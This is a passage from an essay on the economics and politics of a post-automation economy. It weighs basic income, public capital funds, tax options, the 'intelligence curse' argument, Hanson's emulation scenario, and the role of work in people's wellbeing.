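A universal income of 10% of output would give every household in the example $30,000, about the same share of output as the transfer Korinek and colleagues calculated for their extreme scenario. If the government fixed the payment at that amount and the economy grew another tenfold, the payment would fall from 10% of average income to 1%. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, therefore recommend tying the payment to income from capital. They report that trials of basic income have generally found little reduction in work and some improvement in wellbeing, although no country has adopted one permanently. The trials provide less evidence on whether a government could pay for a basic income after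 losing most of its revenue from taxes on wages.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) illustrates that risk. In the simulation, if a government promises a universal income without enough tax revenue, its debt grows explosively. Funding the universal income with an income tax leaves the Gini coefficient for wealth close to its original 0.63, whereas taxes on wealth cut it to about 0.15. These figures depend mainly on how much the simulation assumes investment returns vary between people, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers.

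Broad ownership has the advantage that nobody needs to predict what AI will do. If a public fund owned 20% of all capital in the example, it would pay each household $8,000 a year at first and $54,000 after the change. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares such funds to insurance, because they pay out most when wages and wage tax revenue have collapsed. A government could buy shares early, or AI companies could sign windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises to share exceptional profits. Growiec and colleagues favour giving each citizen a stake, but only if it can't be sold, because otherwise people who needed money would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

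Governments could also share out the income from compute. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan from the AI Futures Project in which countries cap the number of robots and the amount of compute, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits because they would have to pay before building. But a country with few data centres or robot factories would have little to auction.

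Korinek and Lockwood would start with taxes on consumption. A constant 25% tax on spending takes a fifth of people's purchasing power whether they spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also reaches wealth that people already have. But owners who reinvest nearly everything would pay little for decades while their ownership keeps growing. If AI systems eventually absorb most resources without any human consuming them, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly, at about 4% a year in their simplest model. Capital that would grow by 20% a year untaxed could still grow by about 15% after this tax.

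Fast growth would make it easier for capital to escape taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. With returns of 100%, this would take about seven months. Land and other natural resources can't be moved so easily, but they earn only about 5% of income, so taxing them couldn't pay for much redistribution. A tax on tokens might also raise little in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become so abundant that nearly all the income goes to the hardware it runs on.

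Protecting jobs would keep income tied to work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls work that customers want a person to do "human-intrinsic", and laws could add to it by requiring, for example, a human judge or company director. But Korinek expects some professionals to become a "human veneer" who pass on an AI's advice, knowing that their own changes would often make it worse. If a person costs $50,000 a year and an AI that does the job better costs $5,000, a law requiring the person forces customers to pay a $45,000 subsidy, which goes only to people who get one of these jobs.

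Public ownership combined with a universal income paid from its returns seems the most robust of these remedies, because the payments would grow with the economy and wouldn't depend on taxing wages. All of the remedies require a government that wants to help people even when it no longer needs their work.

### Governments that don't need workers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments that get their revenue from AI would have much less reason to help their citizens. States build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and companies treat staff well because staff might leave. If AI earned the revenue instead, spending on people would bring no return. Many parents might still want a human teacher, but that wouldn't ensure that anyone funded the school.

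An economy of AI workers can be compared with countries that live off oil or minerals, which often neglect their people, though results vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway has done better still, with a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

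Drago and Laine argue that ordinary Norwegians benefited from oil because the country was already a strong democracy, and ordinary Omanis partly because their rulers feared revolt. They expect fear of revolt to stop protecting people once AI can detect plots and drones can defeat uprisings. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the website LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo, another of the examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The reader also found it implausible that AI could become able to do every job without being dangerous in other ways.

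Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution would be easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because they could cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. A reader replied that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that they would give rulers a reason to want fewer people. The reply is persuasive, and a democracy that relied on such threats would be frightening to live in anyway.

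Retired people are a better reason for hope. They do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them because, unlike Leontief's horses, they can vote, and because younger people expect to grow old. Retired people are an imperfect comparison, since workers' taxes pay for most pensions and today's soldiers and officials are human. But their example suggests that people can keep political power without being productive, at least while elections still decide who governs. Drago and Laine's argument is therefore a good reason to set up funds and legal rights before workers lose their bargaining power, but it doesn't show that neglect is inevitable.

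### The Age of Em

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines a society where brain emulations, or "ems", make up most of the population and do nearly all the work. Most ems are copies of perhaps a few hundred unusually productive people. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human and lives in a dense city of computer hardware, where it works most of the time and relaxes in virtual reality. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans live outside these cities on income from their investments.

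The low wages follow from ordinary economics. As in Hanson's growth model, owners keep adding copies until an em earns little more than it costs to run. Subsistence here means earning enough to pay for hardware, power and cooling. It need not mean hunger or squalor, because simulating a lavish meal costs hardly more than simulating a meagre one.

The prediction of cities also has a solid basis, because ems who needed to talk to one another would have good reason to live close together. A signal takes at least a tenth of a second to travel from London to Sydney and back, which an em running a thousand times as fast as a human would experience as nearly two minutes.

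The book's account of em society is much more speculative. Hanson expects copies of the same person to form close clans, and he expects many ems to accept being created for one short task and then ended or retired to a slower speed. He draws on what is known about people today, but no human has worked with a thousand copies of themselves. Employers might select ems who tolerate this life, or the ems might organise and refuse it.

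Humans do well in this scenario only if they own assets and keep them. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees almost completely with Hanson and summarises the view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing abundance. Wages would fall to subsistence for everyone, but humans would also own land, capital and robots.

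Ems might not respect the property rights of a tiny, slow minority that owned much of what they needed. Mowshowitz doubts that today's property rights would survive in any world dominated by superhuman minds. Hanson's scenario requires them to last only a short time by the calendar, which makes their survival more plausible, but a typical em would have a thousand years' worth of thinking time in each calendar year.

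The most serious problem with Hanson's *The Age of Em* is its assumption that brain emulations would come before other human-level AI. By late 2026, trained AI was solving famous mathematical problems, while nobody had emulated a human brain. If trained AI could do the same work on less hardware, an emulation might not earn even its running costs. Hanson's argument about wages would still apply to the AI that replaced emulations, but most of the book's social detail would not.

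### If copies counted as people

Caplan notes that if machines have no mental states, their low wages matter no more than a toaster's. An accurate emulation of a person would have a stronger claim to moral standing than most software, because it would reproduce much of what makes the original a person. Giving copies legal rights would create new problems for existing institutions.

If every copy could vote, anyone who could afford to run 101 million copies of a loyal supporter could win every election in a country with 100 million other voters. The law could instead give each original one vote for all its copies to share, but a copy that had lived a separate life for 20 years would then have almost no say. Giving votes only to biological humans would avoid both problems but might leave most of the population unrepresented.

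A universal income would also be vulnerable to copying. If every copy received $30,000 a year and cost $1,000 a year to run, each new copy would yield $29,000 a year. If the government instead divided a fixed sum equally, a thousandfold rise in population would cut each payment from $30,000 to $30. Any society that gave copies equal benefits would therefore have to limit copying. Trammell and Patel describe a slower version of this problem among humans, in which families with the most children make up a growing share of the population once policy has capped inequality.

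Property would also be hard to divide among copies. A thousand copies of someone with $1 million would all remember earning it, but an equal division would leave each with $1,000. The original could sign an agreement before being copied that settled who would keep the money, but every copy would remember signing it and expecting to be the one who did.

Mowshowitz points out that AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights, but with them would probably invest better than people and end up owning most of the capital. AI ownership would affect human incomes much as selling the country's industry to foreigners would. Growiec and colleagues treat AI and foreign ownership as identical in their model, since in both cases the income goes to someone outside the human population it covers.

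Giving AI workers rights could make a copy cost far more than its hardware. A copy made for an hour's work might need ten cents' worth of computing. If the law required its maker to keep it running for 50 years at $1,000 a year, that hour would cost $50,000. Employers would then make far fewer copies, and wages might stay well above subsistence.

### Life without a job

Even a generous income would not replace everything people get from work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people daily structure, contact with others, status and a shared purpose.

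Marienthal's people were poor as well as idle, so it is hard to tell whether poverty or idleness harmed them. A trial in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh (Hussam and colleagues, 2022) gave some people paid work and others similar amounts of money without work. Paid work improved mental wellbeing much more than money alone. This is strong evidence that work can matter for its own sake, but refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill their time. People with money, freedom and friends who are also free during the day might manage much better without work.

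In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists the distribution of meaning and agency as a concern alongside the distribution of income, and asks whether work should be mandatory. Korinek and Lockwood cite a finding that governments should make payments conditional on work only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account. Someone who knows that a routine and colleagues are good for them can volunteer, study or take a badly paid job while receiving a universal income. The case for encouraging work is stronger if people underestimate how much they would miss it, or if one person's decision to stay at home leaves others with less company.

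Subsidised jobs could probably provide routine and company. They might be worse at making people feel needed, especially if everyone knew a machine could do the work better.
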